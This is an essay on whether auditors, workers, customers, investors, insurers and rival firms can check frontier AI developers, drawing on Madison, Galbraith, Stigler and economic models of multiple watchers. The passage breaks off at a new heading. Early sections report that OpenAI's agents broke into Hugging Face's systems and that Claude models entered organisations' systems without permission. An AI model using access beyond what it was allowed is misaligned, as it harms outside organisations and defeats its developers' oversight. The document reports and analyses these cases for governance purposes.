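# Private Parties as Checks on AI Developers: Auditors, Workers, Customers, Investors, Insurers and Rivals

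## What it takes for a private party to check an AI developer

AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current ability. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the best known. Each deals with private parties whose interests differ a little from its own: auditors who examine its systems, workers who build them, customers who buy them, suppliers of chips and data centres, investors, insurers, and rival developers. The hope that these parties might restrain a developer rests on an idea at least as old as James Madison's 1788 argument that one party's ambition can hold back another's. Whether that hope is reasonable for AI depends on what each party knows and what it can do to a developer that resists.

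### What developers decide alone

A developer chooses what to train, when to release it, who may use it and on what terms, and how much to tell everyone else.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that no incident had forced the decision. OpenAI had also paused training earlier in the year, after its own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for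 safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had left the company no choice. Both pauses may have been wise, but each company set the length of its own pause and could have changed its mind the next day.

Developers also decide who gets access to their models. Anthropic chose which organisations could use its Mythos model. It offered the model only to a small group of partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, call the general pattern "innovation by permission". Outsiders reach the best models through interfaces that the developers own. A few cloud companies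 control the computing power these run on, and many of them also develop models.

Private parties also depend on what developers disclose. Each company sets its own risk thresholds and level of transparency, as a commentary on global AI governance in Fortune (2026) complained. After OpenAI made its breach public, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had got into real organisations' systems without permission, and it published them. If Anthropic had not looked, its customers and investors would have had little way of knowing about these cases.

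### The four parts of a check

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the most advanced AI, defines control as the working ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop or reverse that decision while doing so can still change the outcome. Those people must also have something to lose if they fail to act. A private party needs the same four things to check a developer, but since hardly any private party can order a developer to halt, being able to make going ahead seriously expensive also counts.

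Detecting a problem requires understanding the evidence as well as seeing it. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp what it meant until an audit in July, even though they had full access. An outsider with much less access would find this harder.

A challenge is an objection that the developer has to answer before it acts. Rosenbacke and colleagues want it to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through, with a written record of whether the developer accepted the objection, overrode it or ignored it. An objection recorded afterwards proves only that somebody disagreed.

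Stopping means that the training run, release or running agent actually halts. Before a rocket launch, every station answers in turn, and any one of them can hold the countdown with a "no-go", without having to persuade the others. As far as the same authors could tell in October 2026, no AI developer had described anyone outside the company as having this kind of power. They also regard a power to stop that nobody has ever used or tested as only a claim, which seems right.

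AI makes reversing a decision the hardest part. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, much as a carmaker can recall a car, but it cannot get back weights that the public has downloaded. Any check on such a release therefore has to come beforehand.

Much of what outsiders do falls short of this. An evaluator who recommends a delay is giving advice, and a journalist who exposes a flaw is giving publicity. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. Their statement was protest, or something close to it, and it suggests they did not think they could slow development themselves. Advice, publicity and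 protest still matter because they can reach someone who does have power over the developer. If a bank reads the journalist's story and cancels its contract, the developer loses money, but the check came from the bank rather than the journalist.

### Information, motive and leverage

To check an AI developer, a private party needs information about the problem, a motive to act on it, and leverage, meaning that it can withhold something the developer wants or impose something the developer would rather avoid. Most private parties are short of at least one of these.

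Outside evaluators often have the information and the motive to check a developer, but usually they can only examine and warn. Customers and insurers can refuse to buy or to provide cover, but they rarely know enough to tell when they should. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent examination of developers, argues that users, investors and insurers cannot verify a developer's promised safeguards unless a third party sees non-public information and reports conclusions they can rely on.

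Investors have plenty of leverage over AI developers, but their motive is a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that investors could price in risk but more often reward speed. They cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic signed up to $517 billion of computing agreements in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. Investors who back commitments of that size need the next model to sell.

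Even a party with all three may not act. Switzerland's financial regulator, a public body with far stronger powers than any customer or insurer, had voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years. It used many of its powers but never the strongest one, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

This shortage of information is an example of what economists call information asymmetry, in which one side of a relationship knows things that the other side needs and cannot easily find out. A hospital that buys an AI model to help with diagnosis, for example, sees only the test results that the developer chose to publish, while the developer has seen all of them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report whose many contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google, found that outsiders were poorly equipped to judge whether a developer's conduct matched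 its stated principles. It proposed outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and the sharing of information about incidents. It also warned that verification alone would not be enough, because some important claims are hard to check and because governments or standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* distinguishes two responses to a failing organisation, leaving it (exit) and staying to complain (voice). In September 2026, Anthropic had an example of each. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and said that the AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests alignment, stayed and said publicly that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

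Hirschman's main subject was how exit and voice interact. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. If a developer's most worried researchers all resign, there may be fewer internal complaints but no improvement in its safety record.

Customers who want to check a developer by leaving also need a comparable product to switch to. At present they have one. The blog Planned Obsolescence calls ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable", and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another in capability. The blog warns that this may not last. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap, and everyone else, including governments, might come to depend on a single company. Customers could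 then switch only to something far worse, and rivals could do little to threaten the leading company.

### Independence, capture and collusion

A checker is independent when its pay, appointment and future do not depend on pleasing the party it checks. At NASA, for instance, a separate team with its own managers and budget examines any software whose failure could kill astronauts.

A checker is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the party it is supposed to check. The standard example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which took millions in fees from the energy company Enron and kept approving its accounts until both firms collapsed. Capture can happen without a bribe or a plot. The people who can interpret an advanced model's test results have often worked for a developer, or hope to, and that alone may make their reports less critical.

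Collusion, by contrast, is deliberate. A checker and the company it checks, or several rivals, agree to act together against the people the check protects. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Without the agreement, any of the three could have sold a cleaner car and shown that the others could do better. Rival AI developers that agreed to hold back a dangerous model would also be acting together, so judging an agreement depends on whom it harms.

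### The private parties compared

| Party | What it can see | What it wants | What it can do | Where its interest runs with the developer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors and outside evaluators | Whatever the developer agrees to show, sometimes including internal records and unreleased models | Fees, continued access, a name for being right | Refuse to vouch for a claim; publish, if the contract allows | The developer often pays them and can choose someone else next time |
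| Workers | Training, tests and incidents from the inside, though often only their own corner | Pay, good work, a clear conscience, their own safety | Object, refuse a task, resign, report to outsiders | Many own shares, and a successful launch makes them richer |
| Customers | How the product behaves in their own use | Capable, cheap and dependable tools | Switch to a rival; demand terms before signing | They want the stronger model soon, too |
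| Suppliers of chips and computing | How much computing the developer buys, and roughly when | Large orders that run for years | Refuse or suspend service; attach conditions | More training means more sales |
| Investors | Accounts and filings; board papers, if they hold a seat | A return on their money | Withhold funds, sell, vote against directors | A fast release can raise the value of their stake |
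| Insurers | Answers to their own questions, and past claims | Premiums that exceed payouts | Refuse cover, raise the price, require safeguards | A growing industry buys more cover, and harm outside the policy costs them nothing |
| Rivals | Released products, which they can test, and whatever new recruits may lawfully tell them | Market share and talent | Expose flaws, win over customers and staff, sell something safer | They all lose from a costly delay that applies to everyone |

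As the last column of the table shows, every one of these parties gains in some way when the developer does well, which is why it deals with the developer in the first place. The table has no row for third parties, the people whom an AI system affects but who have no contract with its developer. They have nothing to cancel and no position from which to complain, so private checks protect them only where someone else's interests happen to match theirs.

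### Voluntary commitments and the case for law

Private checks matter more in the United States because public authorities there mostly do not oversee AI developers adequately. The main federal commitments of 2026, which six companies made in an accord with the White House, remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." California, New York and Illinois have passed their own AI laws, according to the office of Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. Members of both parties in the House of Representatives have introduced a bill on auditing and incident reporting, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found that neither Congress nor the president was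 in a hurry to act. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the companies' commitment as a path to self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though it leaves questions open.

Others think only public law can check AI developers. Wheeler and Baer hold that power does not regulate itself, and they want an expert federal agency with enforceable rules. In Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, J.B. Branch, who directs AI policy at the consumer group, draws the same lesson from the Hugging Face breach. He calls for mandatory safety tests, independent audits, compulsory incident reports and regulators who can take a dangerous system off the market. Georg Riekeles and Max von Thun had already argued for binding duties on large developers, possibly including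 a legal duty to act in other people's interest, in a 2023 commentary for the European Policy Centre after that year's turmoil at OpenAI.

Their case is strong, and some of the best evidence for it comes from people who favour starting with private arrangements. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that it is weakest when the stakes are highest. A developer facing a halt that would set it back by years can withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work to another country. A statute can at least apply to companies that never volunteered.

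But a statute also needs people who can read the evidence, and governments may not have enough of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives this as part of its case for private auditors. Branch's own list includes independent audits, so the two camps are closer than they sound. Much of their disagreement is about whether private checks build up the expertise that a later law will need or give legislators an excuse to delay it. Banking offers some support for the first view. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its own members and suspended or expelled those that failed, and statute later took over the task. But 60 years passed between the opening of the clearing house in 1853 and the creation of the Federal Reserve in 1913, while AI developers now release new models every few months.

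## The argument that ambition can check ambition

The idea that one power can check another comes from writing about governments. Economists and lawyers applied it to companies much later, but lost much of the original idea in doing so.

### Rome and Venice

In *The Histories*, Polybius, a Greek historian of the second century BC, set out to explain how Rome had conquered nearly the whole known world in under fifty-three years, and he gave much of the credit to its constitution. He thought that every simple form of government decays, kingship into tyranny, aristocracy into oligarchy and democracy into mob rule. Rome mixed the three in its consuls, senate and popular assemblies, and each part could obstruct the others. The senate could check even a consul on campaign, who seemed all-powerful, by withholding his army's grain, clothing and pay. A single tribune, an officer who answered to the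 people, could in turn stop the senate from meeting.

The people were less independent than this suggests. A great many citizens had money in public contracts for buildings, harbours and mines, and the senate could extend a contractor's deadline or release him from the job. Senators also judged the larger civil suits. Polybius writes that citizens were therefore "very shy of obstructing or resisting" the senate's decisions. Like an auditor whose largest client is the company it audits, they had the legal power to refuse but depended for their living on the body they were supposed to check.

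In 1748, the French political philosopher Montesquieu turned Polybius's kind of observation into a rule. He argued in *Spirit of the Laws* that anyone with power tends to abuse it and keeps going until something stops him, and that a government must therefore be arranged so that "power should be a check to power". He separated the power of resolving, which is making or amending a decision, from the power of rejecting, which is only annulling someone else's. He thought nobles, for example, should be able to reject tax laws but not write them, because they stood to gain too much from writing them corruptly.

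Montesquieu also saw that powers can be separate in name only. In Venice, one body made laws, another carried them out and a third judged, but nobles filled all three, and he concluded that they made up "almost one and the same power". An AI developer's evaluators, directors and head of safety could have the same defect if they had all trained at the same few companies and owned shares in them.

### Madison's argument

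In *Federalist No. 48* (1788), one of his newspaper essays defending the proposed US Constitution, James Madison asked whether it was enough to write down the limits of each branch of government and trust to these "parchment barriers". Virginia and Pennsylvania had tried this. Virginia's constitution declared the branches separate but left judges and executive officers dependent on the legislature for their living, and the legislature often decided matters that belonged to the courts. In Pennsylvania, the Council of Censors met in 1783 and 1784 to review whether the government had kept to the state constitution. It found that the legislature had passed laws without first printing them for the public, violated the right to trial by jury, and changed judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed.

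*Federalist* 50, which most historians attribute to Madison, describes what happened next. Some of the council's leading members had served in the government they were examining, the council split into two hostile camps, and its findings did not change what the legislature did. Pennsylvania had, in effect, commissioned an external audit from a body that could not make the legislature act on it. An AI developer's safety policy is a parchment barrier too, if the developer wrote it and can rewrite it.

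Madison, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), gives his alternative. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written this essay, but the internal evidence favours Madison.) Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People who hold power will overstep its limits if nothing stops them. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary."
2. Written limits do not stop them.
3. Elections are the main control on a government, but experience shows that it needs others as well.
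4. Somebody else in the government therefore has to resist, and will do so only with both the legal means and a personal motive.
5. An official has that motive when his own standing rises and falls with the powers of his office, and when those he must resist control neither his appointment nor his pay.

Madison argued that a constitution should give each branch the means, motive and independence to defend itself, in proportion to the attack it can expect. He wrote, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator can block a president's grab for power without caring about liberty, as long as he enjoys serving in a Senate that has power.

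Madison allowed an exception for judges. He argued that because they need rare qualifications, the method of choosing them should aim first at finding qualified people, and that permanent tenure would soon end any dependence on whoever had appointed them. AI evaluators also need rare qualifications, and the developer often chooses them, but they have no permanent tenure to end their dependence on it.

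The fifth premise has held up least well over time. In 2006 the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that American politicians tie their ambitions to their party rather than their branch of government, so Congress checks a president mainly when the other party controls it. If they are right, giving people an office is not enough to make them defend it, and one has to look at where their rewards come from.

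The University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances* summarizes a different complaint, from an early opponent of the Constitution who wrote as "Centinel". He argued that when rival institutions share power, each can blame the others, and the public does not know whom to hold accountable. He preferred a simple government and a watchful public. The same problem could easily arise after an AI accident. The insurer might say that it had relied on the auditor, and the auditor might say that nobody had asked it to examine the part of the system that failed.

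Even if all five premises hold, the argument explains only why each branch would defend its own powers, not why anyone would defend citizens if two branches found it convenient to exploit them together. Madison needed another argument for that, which he had already made in 1787.

In *The Federalist 10*, Madison defines a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, whose shared passion or interest runs against other people's rights or the community's lasting interests. Nobody can abolish factions without abolishing liberty, so the task is to limit the harm they do. A minority faction is easier to control because the majority can outvote it. The remedy for a majority faction is a large republic, which contains so many different interests that a majority will seldom share a motive to oppress anyone. If it does, its members will have trouble discovering their own strength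 and acting together.

This makes Madison awkward to cite in favour of private checks on AI developers. A developer that endangered the public for profit would be a minority faction, and his remedy for minority factions is a vote in the legislature, not pressure from their suppliers and customers. His argument also depends on there being many parties. He warns that when there are few, they can more easily "concert and execute their plans of oppression", and only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

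### "Private as well as public"

Madison extends the principle beyond the state in a single sentence of the 51st essay. He writes that people use "opposite and rival interests" to make up for a lack of better motives in all their affairs, "private as well as public".

Madison's only illustration is the arrangement of subordinate offices so that each holder checks another. A business applies the same principle when it has one clerk approve payments and another sign the cheques. But this works because the owner has authority over both clerks, wants honest books, and can dismiss either of them. Madison does not discuss what happens when nobody has authority over the parties, or when the owner is the one who needs checking. Nor does he explain why private interests would oppose one another rather than combine, although much of his tenth essay is about how they combine. He also calls his devices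 "auxiliary precautions", meaning that they supplement a government's dependence on the people who elect it. A company's directors depend on shareholders, who may want the company to do things that put everyone else at risk.

### Galbraith's countervailing power and Stigler's objection

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith supplied a theory for the private case in *American Capitalism* (1952); *The Essential Galbraith* (2001) includes the main chapter. Economists had taught that competitors restrain a powerful seller, because a textile mill that overcharges loses its customers to another mill. By the middle of the twentieth century, though, many American industries were dominated by three or four giant firms that had an understanding not to undercut one another. Galbraith argued that a new restraint, which he named countervailing power, had appeared on the opposite side of the market, among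 the customers, suppliers and workers who dealt with these firms.

Galbraith thought that countervailing power tended to create itself. A firm with monopoly profits gives the people who deal with it a reason to organise in self-defence, and its profits are worth taking a share of. American steelworkers still had a seventy-two-hour week in the early 1920s, and Galbraith believed that the steel companies' power, more than any organiser's talent, brought the steelworkers' union into being. Big retailers similarly countered the power of food producers. A chain could start making the goods itself, or offer its whole order to one supplier in return for a lower price, but most often it kept the supplier unsure of the next order. A large bank that can move its work from one AI model to another could use that last tactic on AI developers today.

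Galbraith acknowledged that the theory sometimes fails. Small house-builders never gained any power over the firms that sold them materials. More seriously, countervailing power stops working when demand is strong, because a seller with more buyers than it can supply does not need any particular one. An AI developer without enough computing power to serve all its customers has little to fear from one who threatens to leave.

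The later evidence is mixed. *Countervailing Power* (Snyder 2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, reports that early studies often found lower supplier profits in industries where buyers were concentrated. Studies of medicines and hospital services then found that large buyers got discounts only where several suppliers competed for their business.

The economist George Stigler made the most damaging objection to Galbraith's argument in 1954. Two strong parties that bargain with each other may share the gains at everyone else's expense. Suppose a single manufacturer makes a product for $20 a unit and sells it through a single retailer, and that at a price of P dollars shoppers buy 100 − P units. The joint profit of the two firms is (P − 20) × (100 − P), which is highest at a price of $60, when they sell 40 units and make $1,600. Shoppers pay that price whichever firm is the stronger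 bargainer. If the manufacturer is stronger, the retailer might pay it $50 a unit, which gives the manufacturer $1,200 of the profit. If the retailer is stronger, it might pay $30 a unit and keep $1,200 itself.

Shoppers gain only if several retailers win the lower price and then have to compete for customers, which pushes the shelf price down towards $30. Galbraith's retailers did face such competition, so his examples were better than his general claim. In *Countervailing Power*, a paper for the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for competition, Alexander (2020) finds that the right conditions are rare. She argues that when one strong seller meets one strong buyer, their incentives "very nearly" guarantee that they will coordinate against the consumer, and that they break no law because they need no agreement to do it. In one of her examples, American health insurance, concentrated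 insurers paid hospitals less, but patients' premiums still went up.

Stigler's point about prices also applies to risks. A customer with leverage over an AI developer can ask for a discount, early access to the next model, or a promise that the developer will cover the customer's losses if something goes wrong. The customer may well prefer these to a slower, safer release that mostly benefits strangers.

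### A third seat at the table

One response is to include the strangers' representatives in the negotiations. Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed this for government regulation in their 1991 article *Tripartism* and their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*.

They started from a dilemma that arises when a regulator and a company deal with each other year after year. If each expects decent treatment next time, the company will fix problems without waiting for an order, and the regulator can overlook an honest mistake. Both spend much less time in court. But this familiarity is also how capture happens. The standard defences are to limit officials' discretion, make one agency cover several industries, and rotate staff, and all of these also damage the cooperation.

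Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the cooperation between regulator and company but add a public-interest group. The group would receive all the information that the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same power to take the company to court. A captured official could then no longer settle a case quietly. To stop the group itself from being bought or turning fanatical, other groups could compete to replace it. Ayres and Braithwaite also concluded, to their surprise, that some capture is desirable, for instance when a lenient official leaves both the company and the public better off than strict enforcement would.

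Critics doubted that the group would behave as planned. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite gave too little weight to the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their reforms would therefore probably not make regulation serve the public better. *Empowering Stakeholders*, a law article on similar schemes, concludes that they need local issues, groups willing to cooperate, and some power to exclude other participants. A dispute over pollution in one river might meet these conditions, but it is hard to see how the worldwide release of an AI model would.

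Motive is also a problem, because a group that spends years in technical negotiations has to pay its staff. *Responsive regulation and developing economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) suggests that where governments are weak, private parties could earn a fee for each successful prosecution. The fee would give them a financial reason to look for violations, though they would presumably look for the ones that are easy to prove.

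Braithwaite also supplied some of the argument that Madison had left out. In a 1997 article, he argued that private bodies can dominate people much as states do, so powers should also be separated within and between companies, into many more than three parts. In 1982 he had described a practical version, in which a company would write its own safety rules for the government to approve, and its compliance staff would have to tell the government whenever management overruled them. For an AI developer, this might mean that a head of safety must notify a regulator when the chief executive releases a model over her objection. The regulator who receives the report serves as the superior that was missing from Madison's account.

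### Who gets organised

Galbraith expected power to give rise to an opposing power. Many American political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed something similar about politics. Their view, which they called pluralism, was that competing groups in a free society share power and restrain one another.

E. E. Schattschneider attacked the idea that private interests balance one another in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He examined the available lists of pressure groups and found that business dominated them; about two-thirds of the organisations in one congressional index of lobbies represented business. He wrote that the chorus in the pluralist heaven "sings with a strong upper-class accent". He also noticed that the stronger side in a private dispute usually wants to keep it private, while the weaker side wants to draw in the public to change the odds. On this view, people who have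 lost a private bargain turn to government because private power was unbalanced.

Mancur Olson explained why the balance might never come about. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he considered a group whose members would all gain if somebody paid for a campaign. A member will pay for it alone only if their own share of the gain is greater than the cost of the whole campaign. Suppose a product does $10 of harm to each of a million people, and a campaign to stop it would cost $1 million. The campaign is worth $10 million to the group but only $10 to each member, and each can hope that the others will pay. A company with $6 million at stake on the other side will hire a lobbyist.

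Madison found it reassuring that a large, scattered majority has trouble acting together, because he was thinking of majorities that oppress. In Olson's argument the same difficulty is a problem, because the victims of a powerful minority may also be a large, scattered majority.

The pluralists had several replies. David Truman had argued in 1951 that people with a shared interest are a potential group even before they organise, and that politicians take care not to provoke them. Robert Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, and found that different people held influence over schools, redevelopment and party nominations. Jack Walker answered Olson more directly with a survey of American interest groups, published in 1983. He found that many citizens' groups had started with money from foundations, governments or wealthy individuals, who covered costs that ordinary members would not. Reformers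 add that the balance of power depends partly on how institutions are designed. The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016), for example, attributes capture to unequal political power but argues that institutional reforms can counteract it.

Walker's reply is the most relevant to AI, because donors fund much of the independent work on AI safety. It explains how the groups that do this work come to exist, but not whether they can match the companies they face. A group that depends on donations also has to keep its donors happy.

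A workshop held in November 2024 by the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, offers evidence for both sides. Ibison's *AI and countervailing power in the UK* reports that the participants came from eight possible sources of countervailing power, including unions, universities, the media and investors. They complained of secrecy and of scarce funding, for which charities were competing with one another, and they could not agree on one simple demand about AI. But they also recalled how bereaved families, children's charities and fraud victims had united behind a "duty of care" for online platforms and helped to bring about Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. That success shows that scattered people can organise, but it came through legislation.

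### Dean Ball's reading of the Founders

In August 2026 Dean Ball, who leads a small team at OpenAI called Strategic Futures, applied the Founders' reasoning to AI. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) opens with Madison's question about parchment barriers. On Ball's reading, the Founders thought about power in terms of Newton's physics. People and organisations seek power as predictably as planets attract one another, so the solution is to set these tendencies against each other. He says the Founders wanted to prevent too much concentration of power without eliminating concentration altogether, just as a solar system contains bodies of unequal size.

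For AI, Ball wants a balance in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest, and he says no one company or oligopoly should control the economy. He would also consider the balance to have failed if any malicious individual could easily harm millions of people. His main fear is that automation will free rulers from needing anyone's consent. Among other principles, he holds that law should favour individuals and small organisations where it can, that collective action against the gravest risks should be as narrow as possible, and that when an AI system does something with high stakes for bystanders, the act should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation.

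Ball works at OpenAI, one of the companies that most need checking, though his post says the views are his own. Having an interest does not make him wrong, and Madison himself later held high office under the constitution he was defending. But Madison also wrote that no man may be "a judge in his own cause", and Ball's principles leave open who would restrain OpenAI, and by what means. A developer could easily accept his principle of narrow collective action. In a later interview, Berruezo's *Dean Ball (OpenAI)* (2026), he went somewhat further, saying that governments should work out how to slow AI development if they ever needed to, and that OpenAI should be open with the government about things it sees that governments do not. That openness is also a parchment barrier as long as OpenAI decides what to pass on.

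### Vetoes and contracts

Madison's branches held legal vetoes. If the Senate rejects a treaty, the president has no other chamber to turn to, but a developer whose insurer or auditor refuses can try a different one. In Montesquieu's terms, a private party has the "power of rejecting" only over its own dealings, so its refusal stops the developer only if nobody else will take its place. Refusing can also cost a private party money. A chip supplier that turns away a developer loses the sale, whereas a president loses no salary by vetoing a bill.

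Fixed terms matter as much as vetoes. A president cannot dismiss a hostile senator and commits a crime by paying one to change sides, but a developer can lawfully decline to renew an evaluator's contract, hire its best critic, or buy the firm that employs him. Private parties, unlike branches of government, can also leave, but they usually lose their access and leverage when they do.

The motives of private parties also fit Madison's argument less well. He tied a senator's ambition to the powers of the Senate, so that a senator who defended his own position also defended the limits on everyone else's. But an insurer protecting its own position guards only against the claims it might have to pay.

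The weakness of private refusals does limit the harm they can do when made for bad reasons. Madison distrusted an absolute veto because its holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. A single rival or investor that could halt a developer outright might do so for commercial advantage, whereas a customer that refuses for a bad reason withdraws only its own business.

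Contracts can also give auditors some of the protections Madison gave the branches of government. A developer could appoint an auditor for six years, give up the right to dismiss it early, pay the whole fee to a third party in advance, and give the auditor the right to publish its findings. A court could enforce these terms, so the arrangement would still rest on public authority. But the developer would have to agree to them, and it could decline to renew the contract after six years.

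## When several watchers are better than one

Madison wanted every power to face an opposing one, but he did not work out how many opponents are enough, or when adding one does harm. In the 1980s and 1990s, economists studied these questions with formal models, in which they state what each party knows and wants and then calculate what it will do. They found that, depending on the details, an extra watcher, meaning anyone placed to notice and report a problem, can make a powerful party behave better, make no difference, or make matters worse.

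### Catching faults

The simplest argument for having several watchers is that together they are more likely to catch a fault than one is alone. Suppose four people inspect an AI model before its release, and each has a 40% chance of catching any given fault. If their chances are independent, meaning that one inspector's miss doesn't make another's more or less likely, the probability that all four miss a fault is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so they have about an 87% chance of catching it.

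Now suppose that all four inspectors miss the same half of all faults, perhaps because they run the same tests, and that each catches 80% of the rest. Each inspector still catches 40% overall, so their individual records look the same as before. But together they catch only 0.5 × (1 − 0.2⁴), or about 50%, and adding a hundred more inspectors like them could not raise the total above 50%. This is an example of correlated failure, in which several checks fail at once because they rely on the same information, money or motive.

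We can distinguish these two situations by how much the inspectors' findings overlap, but not by their individual records. If two inspectors each find 40 out of 100 faults, they will have about 16 in common when they are independent and about 32 when they have the same blind spot. So when evaluators keep reporting the same problems, they may share a blind spot.

Overlap is also easy to misread. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping twice, multiplying the two catches and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. Software engineers have borrowed the method to estimate the number of bugs. For the independent inspectors, it gives the correct total of 40 × 40 / 16 = 100 faults. For the other pair, who found 32 of the same faults, it gives only 40 × 40 / 32 = 50. Having found 48 different faults between them, they would conclude that they had nearly finished.

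The solution is to add a different kind of inspector. A fifth inspector like the other four would raise the joint rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while one who caught only 20% of the hidden faults, and no others, would raise it by ten points. A hospital that uses a model every day might therefore be valuable on a panel of professional evaluators, even if it would do badly on most of their tests.

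### Getting the truth from interested parties

Catching a fault helps only if the people who can act on it find out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when someone can decide well using only evidence from people who want to influence the decision. In their model, the parties know the truth and can withhold it or be vague, but cannot forge evidence.

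One self-interested party can be enough to bring out the truth. Suppose a developer has tested how often its medical model gives dangerous advice, and the result is a grade from A to E. A hospital knows about the test and treats silence as a bad sign. A developer with an A will publish it. Silence then means a B at best, so a developer with a B will publish too, and so on down the scale, until the hospital can infer that a silent developer got an E. But this works only if the hospital knows which way the developer would like to mislead it. The hospital must also know that the developer ran the test, and it seldom does.

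Competition matters more when the decision-maker is naive or badly informed. But Milgrom and Roberts found that even then, having more parties is not generally enough. The parties' interests must be sufficiently opposed, or the decision-maker must be trying to advance the parties' welfare. Gentzkow and Kamenica, two economists who later extended this work, treat interests as opposed when at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it turns out to be. That party then has a reason to correct any false impression.

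Two AI developers competing for the hospital's contract meet this condition for some faults. Each will point out the other's weaknesses if it knows them. But neither wants the hospital to hear about a fault that both models share, since the hospital might then buy neither. Competition is therefore least likely to reveal faults common to the whole industry, so someone with nothing to sell has to look for those.

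Milgrom and Roberts also assumed that nobody can lie. In *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022), parties can misreport, but bigger lies burden them more, as when a manager takes staff off productive work to fabricate data. In this model, only one way of consulting them is efficient, minimal and robust to collusion: hearing parties with opposed interests one after another and in public. A developer's private briefing to a regulator, with no critic present, does not meet these conditions.

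### Paying people to take sides

Somebody also has to look for the evidence, which costs money. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that hiring two partial experts, one for each side of a question, can be better than hiring one impartial expert to examine both.

In a simple version of their argument, a hospital is running a small trial of an AI model. It will adopt the model everywhere if it gets only strong evidence in the model's favour, and stop if it gets only strong evidence against. If it gets both or neither, it will continue the trial. Investigating either side costs $10,000 and has a 40% chance of finding strong evidence. The hospital can pay a bonus that depends on its final decision, but it cannot observe how hard anyone worked.

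An investigator who examines both sides changes the decision only if he finds evidence on exactly one of them, which has a probability of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. If he examines only one side, the probability is 40%. The second investigation adds only eight percentage points to his chance of a bonus, so the bonus must be at least $125,000 to justify the $10,000 it costs him. With two advocates, each of whom earns a bonus only if the decision goes her way, an investigation gives each a 24% chance of winning. A bonus of about $42,000 is then enough, and the hospital's expected bill falls from $60,000 to $20,000. If the chance of finding evidence is 50% or more, no bonus will persuade a lone investigator to examine both sides.

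An impartial investigator loses money by being thorough, because a second discovery cancels the first. He would also be tempted to suppress the second discovery. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, allows payment for the evidence itself as well as for the decision, and still finds that people who favour one side cost less to hire than impartial ones.

Advocates hide whatever hurts their own case, which is harmless only if their opponent can find it. AI developers already employ plenty of able people to argue for a release, and these people can see all the training records. Hardly anyone with the same access is paid to argue for delay. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument is a reason to create such a job rather than urge existing evaluators to be more balanced. Their model also has a decision-maker who is separate from the advocates, whereas a developer usually makes the release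 decision itself.

### Buying silence

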